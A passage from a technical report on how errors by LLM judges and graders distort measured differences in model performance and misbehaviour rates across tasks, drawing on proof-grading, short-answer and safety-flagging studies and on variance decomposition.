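| Corrected with one pooled pair of error rates | 71.4% | 28.6% | 43 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

With two equal groups, the spread is half the gap, so the true spread of 30 points has shrunk to 12. In the variance formula, the average slope is 0.65, and the three terms are 380, 56 and −292, which add up to 144, or 12 squared. The average slope alone would have reduced the gap from 60 points to 39. The judge's extra leniency on hard tasks removes another 15, leaving 24.

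An evaluator who pools the labels from all tasks finds a false-positive rate of 34%, which is closer to 40% than to 10% because four fifths of the failures are on hard tasks. Correcting with this rate gives an average of exactly 50%, which is right because pooled error rates account for every mistaken verdict in the set as a whole. But the gap is only 43 points, so a correct average doesn't show that the differences are correct.

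The result also depends on how the evaluator chose the attempts to label. Labeling equal numbers of failures from the easy and hard tasks would give a false-positive rate of 25%. The corrected gap would then be 37 points, and the average would be wrong as well, at 57%.

If the false-positive rates are swapped, so that the judge passes 40% of failures on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, the judged rates are 80% and 26%. That gap of 54 points is already close to the true gap, but the pooled correction widens it to 73 points. The correction can therefore move the spread further from the truth when error rates vary between tasks. If the judge instead passed 10% of failures on the easy tasks and more than 70% on the hard ones, the model would appear to do better on the hard tasks. Fiedler found this kind of reversal between two models when one pair of error rates was used for both.

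As with the two judges compared earlier, we can't tell from the judged rates which of these cases applies. Yanagi counts four unknowns for two groups with the same error rates (two true rates, the sensitivity and the specificity), but only two judged rates. If the groups have different error rates, there are six unknowns.

Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates separately within each group of similar responses, correcting each group, and then averaging. That recovers the 60-point gap here. But it works for the spread only if the error rates are constant within each group, and every additional group needs its own trusted labels.

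### Rare behaviours

Differences in error rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of attempts on every task, and the grader catches 90% of these cases. The grader also flags 1% of the harmless attempts on half the tasks and 5% on the other half. It therefore reports misbehaviour in about 1.2% of attempts on the first half and 5.2% on the second. The judged spread is about 2 points, and the model appears to misbehave more than four times as often on the second half as on the first, although the true spread is zero.

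In the variance formula, Var(T) and Cov(T, D) are both zero, so all of the judged spread comes from Var(D). Because nearly every attempt is harmless, the grader's sensitivity hardly affects the result, and nearly the full difference in false-positive rates shows up in the judged rates. More attempts wouldn't help, because they would only measure the grader's false positives more precisely. Even with a faultless grader, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate would take about 50,000 attempts per setting.

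A pooled correction makes the estimated spread worse. The pooled false-positive rate is 3%, which gives corrected rates of −2.1% on half the tasks and 2.5% on the rest. Their average, 0.2%, is correct. If the evaluator rounds the negative rate up to zero, the model seems never to misbehave on the first half and to misbehave in one attempt in forty on the rest.

Even a constant false-positive rate distorts comparisons of rare behaviours, because people usually express these comparisons as ratios. If the true rates are 0.1% and 0.3% and the grader flags 1% of harmless attempts in both settings, the judged rates are about 1.09% and 1.27%, so the second rate looks only 16% higher than the first when it is really three times as high.

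Correcting rates this low requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, an evaluator needs nearly 10,000 harmless attempts with trusted labels, and for a rate of 5% about 47,500. Edwards and colleagues describe a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The estimate of the test's specificity, 0.969, came from only 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

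Checking the flagged attempts often takes less work. In the example above, about 15% of the flags are genuine on the first half of the tasks and 3.5% on the second. Multiplying each share by its judged rate gives 0.18% for both halves, so the apparent difference disappears. This is slightly below the true rate of 0.2% because the grader misses a tenth of the genuine cases.

Checking only the cases a grader flagged can't reveal the defects it missed, and the Rogan–Gladen correction can't estimate them if there are no flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which an LLM judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the judged rate is zero, the correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the grader's sensitivity. If a grader flags nothing in any setting, the judged spread is also zero, and the evaluator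 can't tell whether the model behaves well everywhere or the grader misses every defect.

### Claims that a model misbehaves more in some settings

Developers now publish rates much lower than 0.2%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT, with rates of a few to a few tens per 100,000 turns for many kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 does the labelling, and the researchers caution that the grading may be imperfect. They have a newer model respond to real conversations from an earlier model's deployment, then compare the resulting rates with those measured when the newer model was in public use. The same graders produce both sets of rates, so close agreement shows that the method predicts what the graders will flag. Any mistakes the graders make in both places count toward the agreement.

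Low judged rates offer some protection because they limit the number of false positives. A grader that flags 35 turns in 100,000 can wrongly flag at most about 35 in 100,000 harmless ones. This rules out differences of several percentage points, as in the example above, but a difference of 10 per 100,000 between two settings could still come entirely from the grader.

The limit is much weaker for small parts of the data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for signs that an AI system might undermine users' own judgment, and reports severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. The potential for disempowerment of any kind, including moderate cases, varies substantially between subject areas and is very low in software development. With an overall rate of 0.076%, false positives must be very rare on average. But in a subject area with 2% of the conversations,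 the grader could flag up to 3.8% of harmless ones without exceeding that overall rate.

Many graders give a numerical score, which the evaluator turns into a pass or fail with a cut-off. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score responses from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counts low scores as misaligned. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 40 increased the average reduction in misalignment after training from 1.6 to 6.7 points, while at least 96% of the training runs showed a reduction at every cut-off. Some of that increase occurs because a higher cut-off also counts milder cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checks whether its models stay in the same order as the cut-offs change. This is useful for checking a ranking, but the differences between models can grow or shrink severalfold without changing their order.

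Grader errors have changed the conclusions of real comparisons. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found, after accounting for the automatic grader's errors, that Claude models resisted jailbreaks about as well as its own o3 model in one test.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) is the most direct study of differences between settings. Six models answered 180 questions about made-up cities, films and scientists, under six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them, and another language model, Mistral Large 3, provided the reference labels. Overall, the scorer agreed with the reference on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 answers) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. With so few answers, the differences between prompts weren't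 statistically significant.

Crayton provides stronger evidence from a larger check on matched cases, labeling the answers to four follow-up prompts for 300 combinations of model and question. Two of the prompts were not among the original six. According to the automatic scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the user expressed confidence in their knowledge than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval that included zero, and a second reference model gave the same difference. Two other differences between prompts kept their direction, and one of them barely changed in size. No human checked the labels, so the study shows how much the result depends on the grader but can't fully settle which grader is right.

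Crayton also tried a Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates estimated separately for each prompt from 48 answers. One of the differences that kept its direction was 11.3 points according to the scorer. Reference labels on the matched answers put it at 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The correction put it at 3.2 points, with an interval more than three times as wide, from −14.6 to 19.7.

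## Do graders err more on harder tasks or with stronger models?

A grader can do worse on hard tasks in two ways. Its verdicts can get noisier, which the usual correction handles if the evaluator subtracts the average noise over the whole task set. Its average error can also shift, for example because it gives weak work too much credit, and this changes the slope. Most studies of graders report agreement rates or average errors, which mix the two effects, but their figures often allow a rough estimate of the slope.

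### Weak proofs get too much credit

Mathematical proofs provide the clearest evidence, because experts give them partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, with a marking scheme for each problem. Six language models graded the same proofs, with or without the marking scheme and a reference solution. The table shows each grading model's average error in points.

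| Judge | No reference material | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |

Without reference material, every judge was too generous. The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution did. With the marking scheme alone, o3's scores were about 0.4 points too low on average. Adding the reference solution raised the scores all six judges gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so o3's average error ended up almost exactly zero partly by luck.

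The errors also depended on how good the proof was. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without reference material gave about 1.7 points too many. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than o3 with reference material. If the two groups average about 1 and 6 points, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 2.5 in its grades, a slope of 0.5. If the averages are closer to the ends of the scale, at 0.5 and 6.5, the slope is nearer 0.6.

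These are rough estimates. The 0.8 is a difference between two versions of the same judge, and the 1.7 may be as well, so both slopes assume that o3 with reference material has a slope close to one. The correlation of 0.699 that Ma and colleagues report between proof quality and the "evaluation gap" needs the same caution, because the gap is the difference between o3's scores with and without reference material, not a judge's error relative to the true score. If both versions compress the scale, the gap doesn't show the compression they share.

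A grader with an average error of zero can still score weak and strong proofs too close together. The 1.7 and the 0.8 fit the overall averages in the table if the set contains a little over twice as many weak proofs as strong ones. With twice as many strong proofs as weak ones, the average error would be about zero, but the compression would be just as severe. The best grader in the study, which took the median of five o3 runs with both kinds of reference material, may have a similar problem. A manual check of its larger mistakes found too much credit about as often as too little. But the extra credit often went to proofs whose central claims were false, while correct proofs with an early misstep often got too little.

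Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It graded 90 of its own solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems, and twelve models' solutions to problems from the 2025 international and American olympiads. Without reference solutions, it overrated proofs with true grades from 0 to 4 and was much more accurate from 5 up. It almost never gave a grade below 3. A worthless proof and a perfect one should be 7 points apart, but this judge would place them at most about 4 apart, so the slope over the whole scale is below 0.6.

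On the twelve models' solutions, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.67 with the human grades but were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average grade would have been off by only 1.9 points, so the judge ranked the proofs well but estimated the differences between them poorly. When Mahdavi and colleagues had it first build a marking scheme from reference solutions, the average error fell to about 1.3 points. A reference solution alone hardly helped, with an average error of 2.27 points.

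The scale itself causes some compression, as with yes-or-no ratings, because even random mistakes can only raise a 0 and lower a 7. But random mistakes would leave many worthless proofs at or near 0, and this judge almost never gave a score below 3, so the scale can't be the main explanation here.

### How much of the error is persistent?

Ma and colleagues ran o3 with both kinds of reference material five times and averaged the grades. This lowered the root-mean-square error only from 1.27 to 1.17 points. Suppose each run's error is a persistent part with mean square P plus independent noise with variance N. Averaging five runs leaves P alone and divides N by five:

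P + N = 1.27² = 1.61

P + N/5 = 1.17² = 1.37

This gives N ≈ 0.30 and P ≈ 1.31, so about 80% of the squared error is persistent. Even with unlimited runs, the root-mean-square error would be about 1.14 points.

The estimate is rough for three reasons. The study calculates the error separately for the three proofs of each problem and then combines the results, so squaring the published figures doesn't give the exact average squared error. Any mistakes the experts made also count as the judge's persistent error. And the 80% includes mistakes unrelated to quality, such as a judge's misreading of one particular argument, so it doesn't measure how much the judge compresses the scale.

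Mahdavi and colleagues also tried averaging repeated runs of their graders and found a consistent improvement in only one of the versions they tested. Both proof studies therefore show mainly a shift in average error, with a smaller amount of noise. Neither reports whether the noise is larger for weak proofs.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated nearly complete proofs from the rest quite well but assigned partial credit poorly.

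Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *THE OPEN PROOF CORPUS*, had 13 expert judges mark more than 5,000 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time in a single run and 90.8% with a majority vote of five runs. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. Majority voting removed few mistakes, leaving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 with error rates between 82% and 93% of their single-run rates.

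Giving the judges a reference solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues, who found that reference material had a large effect. The results probably differ because partial credit requires deciding how much each step is worth, which a marking scheme specifies, while a judge can find a fatal error without one.

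Agreement of around 90% still leaves a good deal of compression. *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on computer architecture, provides enough detail to calculate how much. Ten models answered 100 open-ended questions, which gave 925 answers. Eleven experts graded these, with up to three per answer. Three language models then graded the same answers with access to the correct solutions.

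| Judge | Agreement with experts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Slope | A 20-point spread becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.4% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 15.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 87.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 14.6 points |

The last two columns assume the same error rates on every question. Prakash and colleagues had experts rate how hard each question was to grade, from 1 to 5, and the judge did not disagree with the experts more often on questions with higher ratings. This is some evidence against a link between difficulty and error, but it isn't strong, because most of the ratings were 1 or 2 and so the check included few questions that were hard to grade.

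### When there is a short correct answer

Judges make almost no mistakes when grading only means comparing a final answer with a known one. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 to compare the models' final answers with the correct ones. For the 227 questions with whole-number answers, they also wrote fixed rules to find and check the answer. The rules found an answer in 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and their results matched GPT-5's for 99.31% of those.

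The rules seem to have caused most of the 483 disagreements, because they sometimes picked an intermediate number out of a long response. When the response clearly marked its final answer, the rules and GPT-5 differed on only 20 of 44,982 verdicts. In 351 of the 483 cases, GPT-5 accepted an answer that the rules rejected. But even if GPT-5 were wrong in all of these and half of the answers were correct, its slope would be about 0.99.

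The exam also has an unusually good measure of difficulty, the share of students who got each question wrong, which doesn't depend on any model or judge. More than three quarters of students failed 23% of the questions. If these hard questions make up the same share of the checked responses, the disagreement rate on them would be only about 3% even if every disagreement fell on one of them. So questions that are hard for test takers aren't necessarily hard to grade. The check doesn't cover responses in which the rules found no answer, or the 112 questions whose answers are fractions or other expressions, which are harder to compare.

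Even a perfect answer key can understate differences in capability if the true score is whether the model solved the problem, because a model can guess the right answer. With five options and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing, but it scored below 10% without the options. If one in five failed attempts passes by luck, the measured score rises by only 0.8 points for each point of true score (a slope of 0.8), and the error is largest on the questions the model finds hardest.

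### Answers that are hard to grade

Grading students' short written answers falls between grading proofs and grading whole-number answers, because there is a reference answer but students can express the same idea in many ways. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models sort science answers into five categories: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject. The study estimated how hard each answer was to grade and divided the answers by difficulty into five groups of equal size.

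Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, the five models examined most closely were right 2% to 17% of the time, below the 20% expected from choosing a category at random.

The decline is partly built in, because Cong and colleagues estimated each answer's difficulty from the same 17 models' mistakes in grading it. But chance alone would not produce accuracies this low. If 17 graders were each right half the time and erred independently, accuracy on the hardest fifth would still be about a third. Difficulty estimates from a random half of the models also had a correlation of 0.79 with estimates from the other half, so the models tend to misgrade the same answers.

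The mistakes on hard answers also followed a pattern. The models increasingly labeled correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers as partially correct, which narrows the range of scores if an evaluator converts the categories to numbers. They also often labeled partially correct hard answers as fully correct, which raises the average score. The models ran with almost no randomness in their output, so grading again would repeat most of the mistakes.

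The answers that caused the most trouble tended to match the reference answer less closely and differ from other students' answers. An AI model may take unusual approaches more often on some tasks than on others, so a judge that marks down unusual but correct work would make the model look weaker on the tasks where it takes them more often.

### Judges grading their own family

Grader error can depend as much on which model produced the work as on the task. Ma and colleagues had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 grade their own and each other's proofs, using a marking scheme and a reference solution. On average, each judge made its largest errors on proofs from its own family. Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low.

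That gap of 1.5 points overstates Gemini's preference for its own work. The other two judges were also about 0.7 points more generous to Gemini's proofs than to o3's, which leaves about 0.8 points specific to Gemini as a judge. One possible reason for the shared generosity is that Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes. In the manual check, the o3 grader tended to overrate proofs that mirror the scheme's structure, and Gemini's proofs may mirror it more often.

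Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested graded their own proofs less accurately than proofs overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 79.4% of its own proofs correctly and 85.4% of all proofs, and o3 graded 76.9% and 83.1%. Qwen3 did better on its own proofs, with 84.4% against 81.8%. The test set has only 292 proofs, so chance could account for much of any one of these differences. A model that makes a mistake because it can't detect a gap in an argument will probably miss the same gap when grading, which would explain the general pattern even if models don't prefer familiar writing.

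On the computer architecture answers, judges differed in whether they were more lenient toward their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 8 of its own 28 answers that the experts had failed (29%), compared with 15% of the failed answers from other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, passing 3 of its own 45 failed answers (7%) and 12% of the others'. These samples are small, so the true rate for Gemini's own answers could be anywhere from about 15% to 47%.

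The extra credit affects the measured spread across tasks only if it changes the slope. In this sample, Gemini's slope was about 0.69 when it graded its own answers and 0.75 when it graded the rest, which would make Gemini look slightly more even across tasks than an equally uneven competitor.

Grading by a model from the same family can't fully explain why weak proofs get too much credit. Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same overrating whether Gemini 2.5 Pro graded only its own proofs or those of twelve different models.

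### Judges grading stronger models

Evaluators often use an older judge to grade newer models. Prakash and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade both itself and GPT-5.2. By its grading, it answered 52% of the benchmark's reasoning questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 73%. Claude had the correct solutions, so it didn't need to solve the questions itself. Still, the two other judges gave GPT-5.2 higher scores than Claude did, and they disagreed about where GPT-5.2 was strongest.

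| Judge | GPT-5.2 on analysis | On design | On implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.0% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.0% | 80.2% | 82.7% |

Implementation was GPT-5.2's weakest skill when Claude was the judge and its strongest when Qwen was. The standard deviation across the three skills was about 3 points with Claude and 1 point with Gemini, so how uneven the model seems would depend mostly on the choice of judge.

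The three judges also disagreed more about strong models than about weak ones. Their overall scores differed by 6 to 9 points for the four models with the highest scores and by 1 to 5 points for the other six. If each judge had the sensitivity and specificity in the earlier table for every model, the scores would instead differ less for strong models, by about 4 points for a model that is right 75% of the time and 7 points for one that is right 30% of the time. This is because the judges differ more in how often they pass failures than in how often they fail successes. At least one judge's error rates therefore probably changed with the model.

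We can't tell which judge's score for GPT-5.2 is right, because the experts graded only answers from models that were leading in September 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out. Two of the four highest-scoring models are newer Gemini models, which may have benefited from being judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.2 gained 6 points from the same change of judge, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't explain all of the difference between the judges.

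A purely mechanical check can also favor one model over another. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often correct final answers came with valid proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when the proof also had to be valid, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. If the evaluator cares about valid reasoning, checking only the final answer overrates o3 far more than Gemini, even if the check grades every final answer correctly.

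### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Stronger judges usually make smaller errors. Without reference material, GPT-4o overrated proofs by 2.6 points and o3 by 0.9. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges pick the better of two responses, then swapped the order of the responses and counted how often the verdict changed. The smallest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the larger MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96.

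A larger judge isn't more accurate on every test set, though. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to one with 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on a test set designed to mislead judges. On a broader set of comparisons, accuracy stayed about the same (78% and 77%). On a set of technical answers with three possible grades, it fell from 60% to 53%, although the 200 examples are too few to rule out chance.

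Yang and colleagues measure accuracy and bias over whole datasets, so their results don't show whether stronger judges also have slopes closer to one. Testing this would require trusted labels for answers of different quality. The proof studies have such labels, but none of their judges was released after 2025.

### Human graders

Human experts make many of the same mistakes as automatic graders, but less often. When more than one expert graded a proof in the study by Ma and colleagues, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The best automatic grader was within one point of the final expert grade about 78% of the time. In the computer architecture study, the first two experts agreed on all but 84 of 925 answers (91%).

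Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements between their human judges arose because one judge had overlooked an error in a proof. Overlooking an error can lead a judge to accept a flawed proof, but not to reject a correct one.

We can estimate a slope for the human judges from their figures if we assume that two judges make their mistakes independently. If each judge is wrong equally often on good and bad proofs, agreement of 90.4% implies an error rate of 5% and a slope of 0.90. If instead every mistake is an overlooked error, and 57% of proofs are incorrect, each judge must pass about 9% of the bad proofs, which gives a slope of 0.91. Either way, the judges' mistakes shrink differences by about a tenth. The real shrinkage is probably larger, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error will agree. This matters when the judges' verdicts serve as the trusted labels for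 an automatic judge.

These rates also leave out some of the hardest cases. Judges could decline to grade a proof if it was too complex or convoluted, or outside their expertise, so the agreement rate covers only proofs that at least one expert felt able to grade. If models write more convoluted proofs for harder problems, the published rate may overstate how reliable human graders are on those problems.

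### Difficulty, quality and length

These studies measure task difficulty differently. Park and colleagues use the share of students who failed a question, Cong and colleagues use how often judges misgrade an answer, and Ma and colleagues use the quality of the proof. These measures are usually correlated. On harder tasks, models produce weaker answers, and those answers are often longer.

So a judge that is more lenient toward weak answers can seem to be responding to the difficulty of the task. In the proof study, the models averaged 3.09 points on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates and 1.26 on the tests that select the American olympiad team. Suppose o3 without reference material has a slope between 0.5 and 0.6 on both, meaning its grade rises by that much for each extra point a proof deserves, and that difficulty has no effect of its own. It would still be 0.7 to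 0.9 points more generous on the selection tests, because the proofs there are worse. In its grades, the gap between the two competitions would shrink from 1.8 points to about 1.

If a judge's error depends only on the quality of the answer, an evaluator can learn how to correct the scores from trusted labels on any tasks that cover the full range of quality, then apply that correction to the rest. If the judge is also more lenient on hard tasks when answers are equally good, labels from easy tasks will give the wrong correction for hard ones. To find out which is true, an evaluator could compare the judge's errors on easy and hard tasks for answers with the same expert grade. This requires weak answers to easy tasks and strong answers to hard ones, and a single model may produce few of either.

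Another way is to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Ma and colleagues varied the judge's reference material but kept the proofs the same, so only the judge's information can explain why the errors changed. Crayton's comparison of prompts on matched questions, described earlier, does something similar for unsupported claims.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues added filler text that didn't change the substance of the responses, so any effect on the verdict comes from length or from the filler itself. The measured bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length can therefore cause errors on its own, though much less with better judges.

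Length seems to matter even less when the judge only compares final answers. In the exam study, GPT-5 and the fixed rules agreed half a percentage point less often on models that reasoned before answering, whose responses are much longer. When the final answer was clearly marked, agreement was about 99.95% for both long and short responses. The extra disagreements occurred because the rules picked the wrong number out of a long response.

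## What do repeated grading and panels of judges reveal?

Rerunning a judge or adding others usually costs much less than getting trusted labels from experts. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is the standard way to analyze the extra verdicts. It estimates how much of the variation in verdicts comes from each condition that could have been different, such as the judge, the wording of its instructions or the particular attempt.

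### Variance components

The evaluator needs a crossed design, in which every judge grades attempts at every task. Each judge's pass rate on a task is then a sum of parts:

pass rate = overall average + task + judge + judge-by-task + repeat noise

The task part is how far the task lies from the overall average when we average over judges. The judge part is the judge's general leniency. The judge-by-task part is any extra leniency or strictness that one judge shows on one task, run after run. The variance of each part is called its variance component. The theory assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, so three calculations across the tasks are enough to separate the components that matter for the spread:

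| Calculated across tasks | Components it contains |
|---|---|
| Variance of one judge's pass rates in one run | task + judge-by-task + repeat noise |
| Covariance between two runs of the same judge | task + judge-by-task |
| Covariance between two different judges | task |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives first the repeat noise, then the judge-by-task component. A judge's general leniency cancels out because it shifts every task's score by the same amount.

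Suppose several judges have, on average, the error rates of the running example, but each is more lenient on some tasks than on others, in a pattern of its own that shifts its expected pass rates by a standard deviation of 9 points. With 28 attempts per task, the three rows come to about 303, 225 and 144. An evaluator with one run of one judge would report a spread of 17.4 points. Running the same judge repeatedly would lower this estimate to 15, and adding other judges would lower it to 12. The true spread is 20 points, so each improvement to the design makes the estimate less accurate.

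The task component also contains the persistent error that all the judges share. By the variance identity, shared error that is unrelated to the true score is counted as true spread, while shared error that falls as the true score rises can cancel part of that spread. Here, the cancellation leaves only 144 of the true variance of 400. Adding more runs or more judges of the same kind would not change this.

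The two judges should also grade separate attempts. If they grade the same 28 attempts, luck in those attempts affects both judges' scores and raises the covariance between them from 144 to about 171. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate a separate variance component for attempts. The evaluator can also vary the wording of the instructions and estimate components for wording in the same way.

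A simple technical fault can undermine repeated grading. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments of AI systems, with three runs per judge because a single run can't separate repeat noise from a judge's stable reactions to particular answers. At first, the service that passed requests to the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges appeared to have no repeat noise.

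### Repeating one judge

Repetition shows what a judge would decide on average. In the study with 50 repeats described earlier, Yagubyan also had the two judges choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices went against its own majority. Eleven repeats were usually enough for a majority vote to match the vote from all 50. But the two judges agreed on only 76% of the questions. If one response was better on any of the other questions, at least one judge must have settled on the wrong choice there.

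Repeating a verdict adds little information when most of the error is persistent, as it was for the best proof grader. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models decide ten times whether each answer matched a reference. If verdicts on the same item have a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent verdicts. In the half of the study where correct and incorrect answers were equally common, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to from 1.8 down to 1.1 independent ones.

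Yang and colleagues found even higher correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs. A majority vote of five runs of the smallest model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Reliability from a single run

The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures how consistently the yes-or-no items of a test rank the people who take it. For a ten-item checklist whose items have an average correlation of r with one another, it is roughly 10r/(1 + 9r). Anyone with a judge that fills in checklists can calculate it from one set of verdicts, without repeated grading, but the result does not necessarily measure the judge's reliability.

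Zhu tested this reading with short science answers built to contain a known selection of ten claims, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims each answer contained, and 180 answers produced usable verdicts. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

The judge still got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, accepting 10.4% of the missing claims and rejecting 0.1% of those present. If these rates were the same for every answer, the slope would be about 0.9 and differences between answers would shrink by a tenth, which the coefficient doesn't reflect. The close match was also partly luck, because independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470. The judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again.

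In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68. It can't be used alone to estimate either the error rate or the spread in quality, because it depends on both. Answers with a narrower spread and a 10% error rate gave 0.451, while answers with a wider spread and a 20% error rate gave 0.457.

### Varying the judge

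*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gives a full variance decomposition for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers scored from 1 to 10. Five models each answered every question ten times, and the same five models scored all the answers. The table shows the variance components, and its last column gives the square root of the task component.

| Model answering | Task | Attempt | Judge | Judge-by-task and other residual | Spread across tasks |
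|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Qwen appears twice as uneven across tasks as Claude, but the scoring scale may explain part of the difference. As a judge, Gemini gave the three strongest models average scores between 9.6 and 9.9 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for their best answers to stand out. To the extent that the judges share this compression, it lowers the task component for strong models, and this effect would not be visible in the table.

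Zhu and colleagues use the decomposition to argue for rotating judges, so that each judge grades an equal share of the work and differences in leniency cancel out of the average score. But rotation can inflate the measured spread between tasks, because when each task has a single judge, differences in leniency look like differences between tasks. For Claude, this would add 0.43 to a task component of 0.39. An evaluator who wants to measure that spread should have every judge grade every task, or at least subtract each judge's average first.

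The judge-by-task component can be as large as the task component. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different developers score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and management clarity. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from differences in leniency, and 32% from individual models scoring particular transcripts unusually high or low, including any noise. Leniency doesn't affect the spread of one model's scores across transcripts, but this last component does, so a researcher who used one model would typically see a spread about 40% larger than the part all seven share.

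The shared part ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for a measure that only required the models to count specific words and divide by the length of the text. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct measure. The models' sentiment scores had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with one another, but their combined score correlated at only about 0.3 with an established word-list measure. Boustanifar and Mansouri don't treat either measure as the truth.

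Published decompositions often break down the uncertainty of an average score, which can be mistaken for a breakdown of the spread of the scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three judges rated the safety of 141 responses from four models. Differences between judges account for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%, judge-by-response effects for 16.7%, and interactions between judge and wording for 12.4%. The judges' share is large partly because the average covers only 3 judges but 141 responses.

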